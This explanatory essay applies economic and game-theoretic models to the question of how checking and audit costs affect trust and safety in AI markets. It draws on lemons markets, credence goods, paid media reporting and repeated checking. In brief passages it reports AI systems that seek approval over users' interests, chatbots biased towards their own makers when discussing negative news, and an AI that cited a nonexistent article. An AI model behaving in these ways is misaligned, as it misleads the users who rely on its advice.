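# Transparency and audit costs as barriers to trust in AI markets

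## Why the cost of checking and the cost of safety matter

Transparency costs and audit costs are what people spend to find out whether an AI product is safe, or to prove that it is. They arise because an AI developer usually knows far more about its product than users do. Potential users, whether people or organisations, can pay to learn more, for instance by running tests or hiring an expert. The developer can pay to make the product safe, and pay again to convince outsiders that it has done so. If these costs are too high, users may reject products that would have served them well, and developers may stop making such products because nobody can tell them from the bad ones. Research on this problem uses the economics of hidden quality and game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose.

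Suppose a small travel agency wants a program that detects fake hotel reviews. A good one saves the staff hours of reading, while a bad one sends clients to hotels whose owners wrote their own praise. Before subscribing, the agency could collect a few hundred reviews, contact the guests to find out which are genuine, and compare the answers with the program's. The money and staff time this takes is the checking cost, k. The developer has a decision of its own. It could train the program on easy examples and advertise the accuracy it reaches on them, or it could spend more on varied data and on tests against new kinds of fakes. That extra spending is the safety cost, s. ("Safe" here means only that the product does not do the harm the user is worried about. With a hiring tool or a medical chatbot the harm would be worse than a bad hotel.)

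If no user pays the checking cost k, a careless product would sell just as well as a safe one, so the developer has little reason to pay the safety cost s. Users have little reason to pay k if they already expect every product to be bad.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality can shut down a market, using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers don't, so cars that look alike sell at the same price.

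To illustrate his model, suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their car at less than $10,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so no buyer will pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, owners of the better cars in that group no longer sell, and the average remaining car is worth $5,625 to a buyer. Raising the price to $20,000 doesn't help either, because every car is then for sale and the average one is worth $15,000 to a buyer. At any price up to $20,000, the cars on offer are worth an average of three-quarters of the price to buyers, so none sell. If buyers could see the quality and had the money, every car would sell, at an average gain of $5,000.

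When buyers cannot judge quality, good products are driven out of the market. Economists call this adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where the customers who stay when premiums rise are those most likely to claim.

Akerlof also pointed out that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. A developer that spends s on a better review detector slightly raises the reputation of review detectors in general, which also benefits its careless rivals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect the same among the companies building the most capable AI systems, because careful developers bear higher safety costs while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less.

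AI products are also harder to judge through use than cars, whose owners form a good idea of their quality after driving them for a while. Economists distinguish search goods such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect beforehand, from experience goods such as wine, whose quality becomes clear when the buyer drinks it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods to this classification in 1973 (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Customers often cannot verify the quality of a credence good even after consuming it (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020). Much AI output is like this. If the agency's program passes a fake review as genuine, nobody may ever notice, and a client's complaint about a hotel does not prove that the review was fake.

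Some experimental evidence supports treating AI advice as a credence good. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 1,263 participants were given an estimation task and an algorithm's advice, and could not verify how good the algorithm was. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped them recognise bias in it but made their decisions markedly worse. Seeing the correct answer after every round improved their decisions, but users of a credence good do not get that feedback. One estimation task is a narrow base for conclusions about AI products in general, but the result is a reason not to assume that more information always makes checking easier.

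### A game with one user and one developer

An AI developer chooses how safe to make its product, partly based on what it expects users to do, so modeling this market requires game theory. In Akerlof's used-car market, by contrast, the quality of the cars is already fixed.

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes a simple version without checking. An internet provider chooses high or low quality, and a customer decides whether to buy, without either seeing the other's choice. High quality costs the provider more whatever the customer does, so it provides low quality. The customer foresees this and does not buy. Each gets a payoff of 1, where a payoff is a number for how much a party likes an outcome. If the provider had chosen high quality and the customer had bought, each would have received 2.

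The user can now refuse the product, adopt it unchecked, or pay k to check it and adopt it only if it is safe. A safe product gives the user a benefit b, and an unsafe one causes a loss L. The developer earns B from each sale and pays s to make the product safe, whether or not anyone buys it. Checks are always right in this version. The table gives the user's payoff first and then the developer's, with figures for b = 4, L = 8, B = 4, s = 1 and k = 0.8 in brackets.

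| User's choice | Product is safe | Product is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0, −s (0, −1) | 0, 0 (0, 0) |
| Adopt unchecked | b, B − s (4, 3) | −L, B (−8, 4) |
| Check first | b − k, B − s (3.2, 3) | −k, 0 (−0.8, 0) |

The outcome is best for everyone together when developers supply safe products and users adopt them, ideally without paying for checks. This cooperative outcome cannot last in this game, because if no user checks, a developer can save s by making an unsafe product and still get the sale. If enough developers do that, users start checking again. As long as no user refuses the product outright, the market can settle only in a mixed equilibrium, where users and developers are split between their options and nobody would gain by switching.

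To find the share of unsafe products, call it u, compare a user who checks with one who adopts unchecked:

- adopting unchecked yields (1 − u)b − uL on average
- checking first yields (1 − u)b − k

Both users benefit from the safe products. The only difference is that one risks uL and the other pays k. They do equally well when uL = k, so the unsafe share is **u = k/L**.

If a share c of users check and the rest adopt without checking, a safe product earns its developer B − s. An unsafe product earns (1 − c)B, because only the users who don't check adopt it. The two payoffs are equal when cB = s, so the checking rate is **c = s/B**.

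Finally, checking has to be at least as good as walking away. When the unsafe share is k/L, a user who checks gets (1 − k/L)b − k, which is zero or more only if **k ≤ bL/(b + L)**.

With the figures above, 10% of products are unsafe and 25% of users check. A user gets 2.8 on average and a developer gets 3. Some users still check as long as k is no more than about 2.67.

That limit is the most a check can be worth to a user. A check is worth uL, the loss it avoids, to a user who would otherwise adopt blindly, and (1 − u)b, the benefit of the safe products it lets through, to one who would otherwise refuse. A user who is free to adopt or refuse without checking gains only the smaller of these amounts from a check, and that gain peaks at 2.67, when a third of products are unsafe. If a check costs more than that, no user will buy one, so developers have no reason to pay for safety and users refuse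 to adopt.

In these formulas, the share of unsafe products does not depend on the cost of safety, s. Doubling s to 2 raises the share of users who check from a quarter to half, but 10% of products are still unsafe. Halving the cost of checking, k, to 0.4 lowers the unsafe share to 5%, while the checking rate stays at 25%. Turocy and von Stengel find the same pattern when a software vendor inspects its customers for licence violations, where each side's behaviour settles at the level that makes the other side indifferent between its options. Lowering the cost of safety therefore reduces how often users check but not the share of unsafe products, which falls when checking costs less.

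It never removes all of them, since k/L is above zero whenever k is. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) similarly find no equilibrium free of fraud, using a more elaborate model in which customers search among suppliers whose work they cannot judge.

### Why cheap checking is not enough

The same game has a much worse equilibrium, in which every developer makes an unsafe product and every user refuses it. A user who adopted would lose L, and one who checked would lose k and find the product unsafe. Users lose nothing by refusing, so they keep refusing. A developer who switched to safety would pay s and still sell nothing, so developers keep making unsafe products. This holds for any k above zero.

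A market where users refuse AI products can recover only if both users and developers change their behavior. Checking is worthwhile for users only if more than k/b of products are safe, which is 20% with these figures. Making a product safe is worthwhile for developers only if more than s/B of users check, which is 25%. A single developer with an excellent product cannot get enough users to check, and a single careful user cannot get enough developers to make safe products. Cutting k to a tenth of its value lowers the first threshold from 20% to 2%, but a market with no safe products still falls short of it.

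Turocy and von Stengel find something similar when they add an opt-out clause to the internet contract that lets customers leave if the service is poor. High quality with a purchase then becomes an equilibrium, worth 2 to each side, but low quality with no purchase remains an equilibrium too. Cheap checking likewise makes a good outcome possible in an AI market, but whether the market reaches it depends on something else.

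### How a market reaches one state or the other

Evolutionary game theory addresses this question by following a whole population over time. Biologists developed it to study animals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that the "evolution" can also be cultural, a change in beliefs and norms. People in such a model don't have to work out an equilibrium. They notice who is doing well and copy them, which is arguably closer to how a travel agency picks its software.

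The usual equations for this are the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, who apply them to users dealing with the same AI system again and again, use a form that amounts to this:

growth of a strategy's share = its present share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. In one example of the game above, 30% of products start out unsafe, half of users adopt without checking, a quarter check and a quarter refuse. Adopting without checking earns 0.4, checking earns 2 and refusing earns 0, for an average of 0.7. Only checking beats the average, so more users check. Once more than a quarter of users check, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones, and safety spreads too.

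The market does not settle there. Once fewer than 10% of products are unsafe, users who skip the check do better than those who pay for it, so fewer users check. When fewer than a quarter of users check, unsafe products become profitable again. The shares keep cycling in this way, and Turocy and von Stengel note that the long-run averages in such a process come close to the equilibrium figures, here 10% of products unsafe and 25% of users checking. A regulator who measured the market in a good year would think it safer than it is on average.

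If the market instead starts with 90% of products unsafe, 90% of users refusing and 10% checking, then checking earns −0.4. This is less than refusing earns, so the few who check stop. Developers see that safety is unprofitable, and the last safe products disappear. The costs are the same in both cases, so the starting point determines whether the market works or fails.

A market that has collapsed in this way is also hard to restart through small experiments. Anyone who deviates alone does strictly worse, so the state is evolutionarily stable, meaning that different behavior by a few newcomers cannot spread. This stability is the main thing the evolutionary view adds, since an ordinary equilibrium analysis would identify both the good and the bad state without showing which to expect.

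The one-shot game leaves out experience with a particular product. A user who has checked a system several times may begin to check it less often, and *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) defines trust as this habit of checking less.

### Disclosure, audit and penalty

Governments and companies have several ways to change the payoffs in this game. They differ in which number they change and in who pays.

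**Disclosure** is information that a company publishes about itself or its products. It lowers k. If the agency can read a trustworthy accuracy figure for different kinds of reviews, it doesn't have to spend a week contacting guests. Turocy and von Stengel analyze the ideal case, where the customer sees the quality at no cost before deciding. The provider then chooses high quality and the customer buys, so the bad equilibrium no longer exists.

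Real disclosure falls well short of that. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that AI providers generally have an incentive to reveal what is favourable and to hide the rest or make it hard to understand. Where disclosure is costly, even some sellers of good products may not disclose. Brundage and colleagues add that many details relevant to safety are confidential for legitimate reasons and take an expert to interpret. A long technical document that the agency cannot follow barely changes k.

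An **audit** is a systematic examination of a product or company by a qualified party, against stated claims or standards. Its **assurance** is the confidence it gives an outsider that a claim is true. By Brundage and colleagues' definition, assurance depends partly on what the audit covered, how much access the auditor had and which methods the auditor used. An auditor who reads only the developer's own test results can offer less assurance than one who reruns the tests.

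Audits can lower k a great deal because many users can rely on the same one. If the developer pays the auditor, and only developers of safe products buy audits, the fee effectively adds to s. Suppose an audit lowers k from 0.8 to 0.2, the cost of reading the report, and raises s from 1 to 1.2. The unsafe share falls from 10% to 2.5%, and the average user's payoff rises from 2.8 to 3.7, but the developer's falls from 3 to 2.8. So in a market that already works, developers in this game would rather not have the audit, even though users gain more than developers lose. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect audited companies to win customers from their rivals, an effect the game leaves out because every sale brings in the same B. But they also warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will be at a disadvantage.

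A **penalty**, F, is what a developer loses through fines or liability whenever a user adopts an unsafe product. It makes being unsafe less profitable but doesn't change k. If F is smaller than s, the checking rate falls to (s − F)/(B − F), but the unsafe share stays at k/L. A penalty of 0.5, for example, cuts checking from 25% to about 14% and leaves 10% of products unsafe, because users check less often, by just enough to cancel the deterrent. Once F is larger than s, safety is the better choice wherever users adopt, even if none of them check, so the cooperative outcome becomes an equilibrium.

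Even a heavy penalty of this kind does not help if nobody buys, because an unsafe product with no users incurs no fine. A government could instead fine developers for offering an unsafe product, whether or not anyone uses it. If F exceeds s, a developer with no customers would then still prefer to make its product safe, though it might leave the market instead. The authority that imposes the fine would also have a checking cost, because it has to find out which products are unsafe.

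## A model in which users pay for reporting on AI developers

The game in the previous section assumed that users check products themselves and are always right. But the travel agency is more likely to read a review of fake-review detectors than to contact hundreds of hotel guests, and the reviewer may be wrong. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) model a market in which users can buy such advice. They ask whether press coverage alone, without a regulator or fines, could lead developers to build safe products and users to adopt them.

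The model starts from real cases. In May 2024, Google's new AI answers in search suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. A tweet about it went viral, news outlets picked it up, and Google adjusted the feature. When the Guardian reported that Apple contractors were listening to recordings from the voice assistant Siri, Apple apologised and let users decide whether to opt in. OpenAI dropped contract clauses that barred departing employees from disparaging it after Vox uncovered them. In the model, coverage influences developers only by changing which products users adopt, whereas in these cases the embarrassment alone may have been enough.

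### The payoffs

A developer makes either a safe product, at extra cost s, or an unsafe one. A user can refuse every product, adopt every product, follow free advice, or follow paid advice. The free outlet doesn't investigate, so its advice is a coin flip. The paid outlet investigates, is right with probability q, and charges users k to cover the cost of investigating. Users who follow advice adopt a product if the outlet calls it safe and refuse it otherwise.

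The table gives average payoffs, with the user's first and the developer's second. As before, b is a user's benefit from a safe product, L is the loss from an unsafe one, and B is the developer's revenue from a sale. The figures in brackets use the paper's standard settings: b = 0.4, L = 0.8, B = 0.4, s = 0.1, k = 0.1 and q = 0.9. Apart from k, these are the previous section's payoffs divided by ten.

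| User's choice | Product is safe | Product is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0, −s (0, −0.1) | 0, 0 (0, 0) |
| Adopt blindly | b, B − s (0.4, 0.3) | −L, B (−0.8, 0.4) |
| Follow free advice | b/2, B/2 − s (0.2, 0.1) | −L/2, B/2 (−0.4, 0.2) |
| Follow paid advice | qb − k, qB − s (0.26, 0.26) | −(1 − q)L − k, (1 − q)B (−0.18, 0.04) |

Reporting errors hurt safe developers as well as users. If the paid outlet is 90% accurate, a safe developer loses a tenth of the sales it would have made to the outlet's readers, and an unsafe developer still sells to a tenth of them.

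### When paid advice is worth its price

Whether a user should pay depends on how many developers are safe. Call that share y. The average payoffs are:

- refusing: 0
- adopting blindly: yb − (1 − y)L
- following paid advice: yqb − (1 − y)(1 − q)L − k

Free advice always earns half as much as blind adoption, so it can never beat both blind adoption and refusal. Paid advice can. It beats refusal when

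**y > [k + (1 − q)L] / [qb + (1 − q)L]**

and it beats blind adoption when

**y < [qL − k] / [qL + (1 − q)b]**

With the standard figures, the first boundary is 0.18/0.44, or about 41%, and the second is 0.62/0.76, or about 82%. If fewer than 41% of developers are safe, there are too few good products to find, and readers lose a lot when the outlet occasionally endorses a bad one. If more than 82% are safe, the advice seldom prevents a loss and sometimes leads a reader to reject a good product.

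A higher price narrows this window from both sides. The boundaries meet at y = L/(b + L), here two-thirds, where blind adoption breaks even, and the price at which they meet is

**k = (2q − 1) × bL/(b + L)**

This comes to about 0.21. For checks that never fail, the previous section found a limit of bL/(b + L), which is about 0.27 on this scale. The factor 2q − 1 is a discount for errors, equal to 1 for perfect advice and 0 for advice no better than a coin flip. At a price of 0.1, advice must be right at least 69% of the time to be worth buying, however many developers are safe.

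Developers gain sales from safety only among users who follow paid advice, because everyone else treats safe and unsafe products alike. If a share c of users follow paid advice, a safe product earns its developer c(2q − 1)B more in sales than an unsafe one and costs s more to make. If every user followed paid advice, safety would be profitable as long as s is less than (2q − 1)B, which is 0.32 here. At the standard safety cost of 0.1, safety becomes profitable once about 31% of users follow paid advice.

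The market is in balance when 31% of users pay for advice, the rest adopt without it, and 18% of products are unsafe. About one in seven adoptions is of an unsafe product. Perfect advice at the same price would lower the unsafe share of products to 12.5%, while free advice that is 90% accurate would lower it to about 5%. At these settings, the price of advice therefore raises the unsafe share more than its errors do. As in the simpler game, the cost of safety, s, does not affect the unsafe share when the market is in balance.

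### The thresholds in the simulations

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues use replicator dynamics to simulate the market, starting with a quarter of users in each of the four groups and half of developers safe. Their main measure is the average cooperation rate, which is the mean of the share of developers who are safe and the share of users who adopt. They find that expensive advice, a high cost of safety or unreliable advice can each destroy cooperation, and that advice has to be more accurate when either cost rises. When advice is 90% accurate, the limits are about 0.35 for its price and about 0.25 for the cost of safety.

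Neither number matches the boundaries derived above, 0.21 and 0.32. The reason is fairly clear for the cost of safety. The figure of 0.32 assumes that every user already follows paid advice, but only a quarter do at the start of the simulations. At a safety cost of 0.25, developers do better by being unsafe until 78% of users follow paid advice. Until then, the share of safe developers falls, and if it drops below 41%, users do better to refuse everything. A market can therefore collapse at a safety cost it could have withstood if more users had followed paid advice from the start.

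The limit on the price of information is harder to explain because, at 0.35, it is higher than the derived limit of 0.21. At a price of 0.3, either refusing or adopting blindly is better than paying, whatever the share of safe developers. Even an infallible outlet would be worth no more than 0.27. An average over a simulated run can still show some cooperation above that price, since it includes the early period before losing strategies die out. The cooperation rate is also a loose measure, since it is 0.5 both in a market full of safe developers with no customers and in one where everybody blindly adopts unsafe products. These effects blur the boundary but probably don't explain so large a gap in a long run. The derived limit is the better guide to what users would go on paying.

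### Vigilance and complacency

As in the simpler game, full cooperation cannot last, and the market circles around the balance point.

Suppose 70% of developers are safe and half of users follow paid advice, while the rest adopt blindly. Users who pay for advice earn about 0.13 and blind adopters earn 0.04, so more users start paying. Safe developers also earn more than unsafe ones, so safety spreads. Once more than 82% of developers are safe, blind adopters do better because they get nearly the same products without paying for advice, and users cancel their subscriptions. When fewer than 31% of users still follow the advice, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones and their number grows, which harms the users who cancelled. Eventually these losses make paid advice worthwhile again.

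The cycle can fail at the last step. If the share of safe developers falls below 41% before enough users have resumed paying, refusal becomes the best choice and the market may never recover. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give two runs, both with a safety cost of 0.2 and an information cost of 0.05, in which markets with similar starting shares had different outcomes. The market that began with 50% safe developers kept cycling, while the one that began with 45% ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing.

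The cycle would also cause the outlet to lose readers when products are safest, which is when its past work has succeeded. Yet the model assumes that the outlet is always available, and just as accurate, when users return. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the media choose whether to investigate.

### How often the market collapses

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tested how much the outcome depends on the starting point by varying the initial shares in steps of two percentage points and running the model from 1,172,286 starting states. Full defection, with every developer unsafe and every user refusing, was the outcome in 38.6% of runs. The average cooperation rate across all runs was 0.54.

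Hardly any individual market is near that average, because markets in this model either work rather well or collapse. If the collapsed markets contribute almost nothing to the average, the others must average about 0.88, which is close to the rate of 0.87 implied by the balance point derived above.

The 38.6% counts every starting mixture equally, but real markets don't start at random, so it is not the probability that a real AI market would fail. A market in which few developers have yet invested in safety starts on the side that favors collapse. The figure also depends on how quickly users and developers switch. The paper's equations multiply each strategy's growth by one minus its share, unlike the usual replicator dynamics. This doesn't move the boundaries derived above, but it changes the speed of switching and so may change which starting states collapse.

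In these equations, a market in full defection stays there because users and developers only copy what others already do. In simulations of smaller markets, with 100 users and 50 developers, players occasionally switch to a different strategy at random (a mutation). With an information cost of 0.05 and a safety cost of 0.1, these markets consistently moved from full defection to high levels of cooperation.

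Two features of the model make it easier for a market to escape collapse. First, mutation keeps supplying a few safe developers and a few users who pay for advice, and both must be present before either can succeed. Second, players sometimes copy others who earn less than they do. A player compares its average payoff with another's and copies with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other's advantage and β, set to 1, is the strength of selection. In a collapsed market, a user who tries paid advice earns 0.13 less than one who refuses it. A refuser who makes the comparison will still copy that user about 47% of the time, so paying for advice can persist by chance for quite a while even though it is unprofitable.

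Correia da Fonseca and colleagues report that their finite-population results hold for other settings as long as β is at least about 1 and the mutation rate is at least about 0.1. Their main runs use lower mutation rates, 0.01 for users and 0.02 for developers. At a rate of 0.1, one decision in ten is a random experiment. That may be true of people trying out apps, but it seems high for companies deciding whether to pay for safety.

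In *Cooperation under Indirect Reciprocity and Imitative Trust* (2010), simulated populations that began with only unconditional defectors also escaped that state through mutation, then cycled endlessly between collective cooperation and defection. But in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) re-examined two classic models that had assumed all mutations were equally likely, and found that both produced less cooperation under other reasonable assumptions. The AI simulations also assume equally likely mutations, so a user who has been refusing everything is as likely to try paid advice as to start adopting blindly. If users who distrust AI products seldom think of subscribing to an outlet that reviews them, escape will take longer.

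### Relaxing the assumptions

The model has only two outlets, and the free one is worthless. Much free reporting is better than that. Most people who heard the pizza story, for example, paid little or nothing for it. Suppose the free outlet were right 80% of the time. The paid outlet's extra ten points of accuracy would then be worth at most 0.08 to a user, less than its price of 0.1, so nobody would subscribe. Yet the market would be safer, with 11% of products unsafe in equilibrium, compared with 18% when users rely on the paid outlet. Free reporting can therefore improve safety more than paid reporting that is more accurate, provided that somebody else pays for the investigating.

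The advantage does not extend to products that are expensive to make safe, which need more accurate reporting. With 80% accuracy, developers benefit from making a product safe only if the cost of doing so, s, is below 0.24. With the more accurate outlet, s can be as high as 0.32.

Each user in the model also follows a single source, but real users hear from many. If three free outlets are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a user who follows the majority is right 89.6% of the time, almost as often as the paid outlet. If all three repeat the same press release, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave the question of how users combine contradictory sources to later research.

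The outlets in the model are also unbiased, in that their mistakes fall equally on safe and unsafe products. The paper acknowledges that many commentators are enthusiastic or hostile about AI in general. It suggests modelling this with an outlet that begins by trusting or distrusting every developer and changes its mind only if its investigation finds the truth.

Under the same payoffs, a trusting outlet and a distrustful one are useful in different markets, even if each finds the truth 80% of the time and charges 0.1. The trusting outlet endorses all the safe products and a fifth of the unsafe ones, while the distrustful outlet endorses four-fifths of the safe products and none of the unsafe ones. Both put the same pressure on developers as the 90% accurate outlet did, and users would still pay at most 0.21 for either. However, the trusting outlet is worth its price when between 46% and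 84% of developers are safe, and the distrustful one when between 31% and 80% are. A distrustful press can therefore help a market recover from a worse state, while a trusting one leaves slightly fewer unsafe products once the market is working.

Bias in favour of a particular company is worse because it weakens the link between safety and sales. A source that endorses a developer regardless of its product gives that developer no reason to pay for safety. AI systems may be such sources, since people now use them to look up news. For *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own maker's controversies than about other companies'. The paper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

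The measured bias of xAI's models was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean complete favour towards their maker and complete disfavour towards everyone else. Finke and Casper argue that such a number understates the effect, because no usable model could come near 1. Their experiment measured how the models talked about a story, not whether users trusted the wrong product as a result. Still, a user who asks a company's chatbot whether that company is reliable may get biased advice, and asking repeatedly will not average out the bias.

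The model's most influential assumption may be that an unsafe product harms only the person who adopts it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say their model covers a patient misled by a health chatbot but leaves out wider harms such as copyright violations, biased decisions against minority groups and political polarisation. Users have little reason to pay for advice about harm to others. If half of the loss of 0.8 fell on other people, the unsafe share at equilibrium would rise from 18% to 35%, even though each unsafe product would do the same total damage.

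### Learning from other users

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) adds harm to others to the model and replaces the paid outlet with word of mouth. In the game, a village has two genies, which represent AI agents. One aims only to leave people feeling that their wish came true. The other weighs the possible harms of each wish before granting, changing or refusing it, which makes it less convenient for the person asking. Part of the harm from a wish falls on other villagers, who hear about it from one another and remember it.

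Word of mouth is free, but it takes adopters to produce it. In the model, a villager starts to take the community's experience seriously only once a large enough share of the village uses the careful agent, and this threshold differs from person to person. This creates a tipping share, below which the village tends to drift back to the agent that seeks approval and above which the careful agent very probably takes over completely. The careful agent has the long-run advantage only if the tipping share is below one half. When nobody uses the careful agent at first, reaching the tipping share takes a run of lucky trials, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of villagers who form independent opinions. The paid outlet in the other model is useful even to its first subscriber, as long as enough developers are safe, whereas word of mouth gives early adopters almost no information.

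The two models also differ in what happens after the safer option wins. With paid advice, complacency lets unsafe products return, but the users who adopt them suffer the loss and have a reason to start paying again. In Lewis-Sandy's village, the careful agent wins permanently. Villagers switched because they kept hearing about harm done by its rival, and those reports stop once nobody uses the rival. If the careful agent weighs harms differently from the community, for instance by guarding against dishonesty while ignoring greed, the damage can continue and nothing in the model corrects it. This happens only if the agent is also much more useful to individuals than its rival was, because a badly aligned agent would not otherwise have won.

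Word of mouth also requires that users can tell, at least in hindsight, when a wish went wrong. Lewis-Sandy assumes they can, but with a credence good such as the travel agency's review detector, users often don't know that there is a failure to report.

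## A model in which users check an AI system repeatedly

A travel agency that subscribes to a review detector might test a sample of its verdicts every month at first, and only occasionally once the program has proved reliable. A newer group of models covers users' behavior over many such rounds and treats the drop in testing as trust.

### Trust as checking less often

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) presents an early model in which users check an AI system repeatedly. Game theorists had mostly measured trust by whether people cooperate. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* argues that this confuses cooperation with trust, which is only one of its causes. An agency that adopts an AI program but tests every verdict is cooperating without trusting it. The number of checks shows how far the agency trusts the program, and an outsider can count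 them without knowing what anyone at the agency thinks.

Han and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In their version, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, and a pair plays 50 rounds on average. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A player using it has to check what the partner did, which in this model lowers the player's payoff by k every round.

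The trusting strategy starts as tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, the player cooperates by default and checks the partner's move with a probability of 25% each round. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to tit-for-tat. With a reliable partner, the player makes about 15 checks in 50 rounds.

The model also contains a con artist, who cooperates until the partner stops looking and then defects for good. The con artist gets away with about four rounds of cheating when the chance of a check is 25%, and about 21 rounds when it is 4%.

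When checking cost nothing, tit-for-tat and the trusting strategy both did well. At costs up to about 0.3, the trusting strategy was the most common, and at high costs most players defected. Adding trust usually raised cooperation, but when checks cost little and trusting players rarely made them, con artists flourished and there was less cooperation than if nobody had trusted. Very high stakes also favoured con artists in short relationships, because one betrayal was then worth more than the cooperation it ended.

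*Disentangling trust from cooperation* also models players who sometimes make mistakes. A single mistake can lead two tit-for-tat players to retaliate against each other for many rounds, whereas a trusting player overlooks most mistakes because it rarely checks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust helped cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of rounds. But cutting the chance of a check from 25% to 4% reduced cooperation in that game, while increasing cooperation in games where cheating is less tempting. How much a user should check therefore depends on how much the other side would gain by cheating.

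### Whether people behave this way

People do seem to check less over time. In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke ran an experiment with 152 participants in which one player decides whether to rely on another. They varied whether the first player could observe the second's conduct and at what cost. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* cites the experiment as evidence that people check less when checking has a cost, and less in later rounds than in early ones.

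*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds field evidence from programming. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

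Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, in which reviewers approve by reflex, rather than a reasoned increase in trust. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. This argument is questionable because the definition used here counts inspecting less as trust. Reviewers would also have had less to comment on if the code had improved. The study did not measure code quality, and the AI agents received updates during the period, so it cannot show whether the reviewers were careless or right to inspect less.

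Interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) match the trusting strategy more closely. Users of AI agents adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system. One user went back to verifying after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, much as the trusting player returns to tit-for-tat. But some users kept approving an agent's actions and checked only whether the result seemed to work. This behavior can't occur in the models because, in the models, a check always reveals the truth.

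### Five kinds of user

Bashir and colleagues move the trusting strategy from a game between equals to a market with users on one side and developers on the other. A user and a developer meet for ten rounds. The developer is either safe in all ten or unsafe in all ten. The user follows one of five strategies:

- **Never adopt.**
- **Always adopt**, without checking.
- **Check every round.** This is tit-for-tat: adopt in the first round, and afterwards adopt only if the last round was safe.
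- **Trust.** Begin by checking every round, and after three safe rounds keep adopting and check with a probability of 25%.
- **Give up.** Begin by checking every round, and after three unsafe rounds keep refusing and check with a probability of 25%, in case the developer has improved.

A user gains b = 4 from a round with a safe product and loses L = 0.8 from a round with an unsafe one. The developer earns B = 4 from each round in which the user adopts. Safety costs s = 0.5 a round, and the penalty F is 0.1 for each round in which the user adopts an unsafe product. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the user's first.

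| User's strategy | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Always adopt | 4, 3.5 | −0.8, 3.9 |
| Check every round | 4 − k, 3.5 | −0.08 − k, 0.39 |
| Trust | 4 − 0.475k, 3.5 | −0.08 − k, 0.39 |
| Give up | 4 − k, 3.5 | −0.08 − 0.475k, 0.39 |

A trusting user with a safe developer checks in each of the first three rounds and then in a quarter of the remaining seven, which makes 4.75 checks in ten rounds, or 0.475 per round. This is less than half as many checks as a user who checks every round would make, and the reduction would be larger over more rounds.

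An unsafe developer earns 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 a round from a user who always adopts. A user who checks adopts once, discovers the problem and refuses in the other nine rounds, so the developer's average falls to 0.39 a round.

Two features of these payoffs affect everything that follows. First, the harm from an unsafe product is only a fifth of the benefit from a safe one, so adopting without checking is better than refusing unless more than five-sixths of developers are unsafe. Second, users who check keep paying for checks after they stop using the product. An agency that had cancelled its subscription would be unlikely to keep testing the program at full cost, so the model overstates the cost of checking when many developers are unsafe.

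### How many users have to check

Suppose every user adopts at the start, a share c of them check in one of the three ways, and the rest adopt blindly. A safe developer earns 3.5. An unsafe one earns 3.9(1 − c) + 0.39c, or 3.9 − 3.51c. The two are equal when c = 0.4/3.51, which is about 11%. In general,

**c = (s − F) / [(B − F)(1 − 1/r)]**

where r is the number of rounds. In the one-shot game with a small penalty, the corresponding share was (s − F)/(B − F), about 10% at these settings. The extra factor is there because a user in the repeated game discovers an unsafe product only after adopting it once. If the relationship lasted two rounds, about 21% of users would have to check.

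So roughly one careful user in nine is enough to keep developers honest towards the other eight. This protects users who can't check, but it also gives each user a reason to leave the checking to others.

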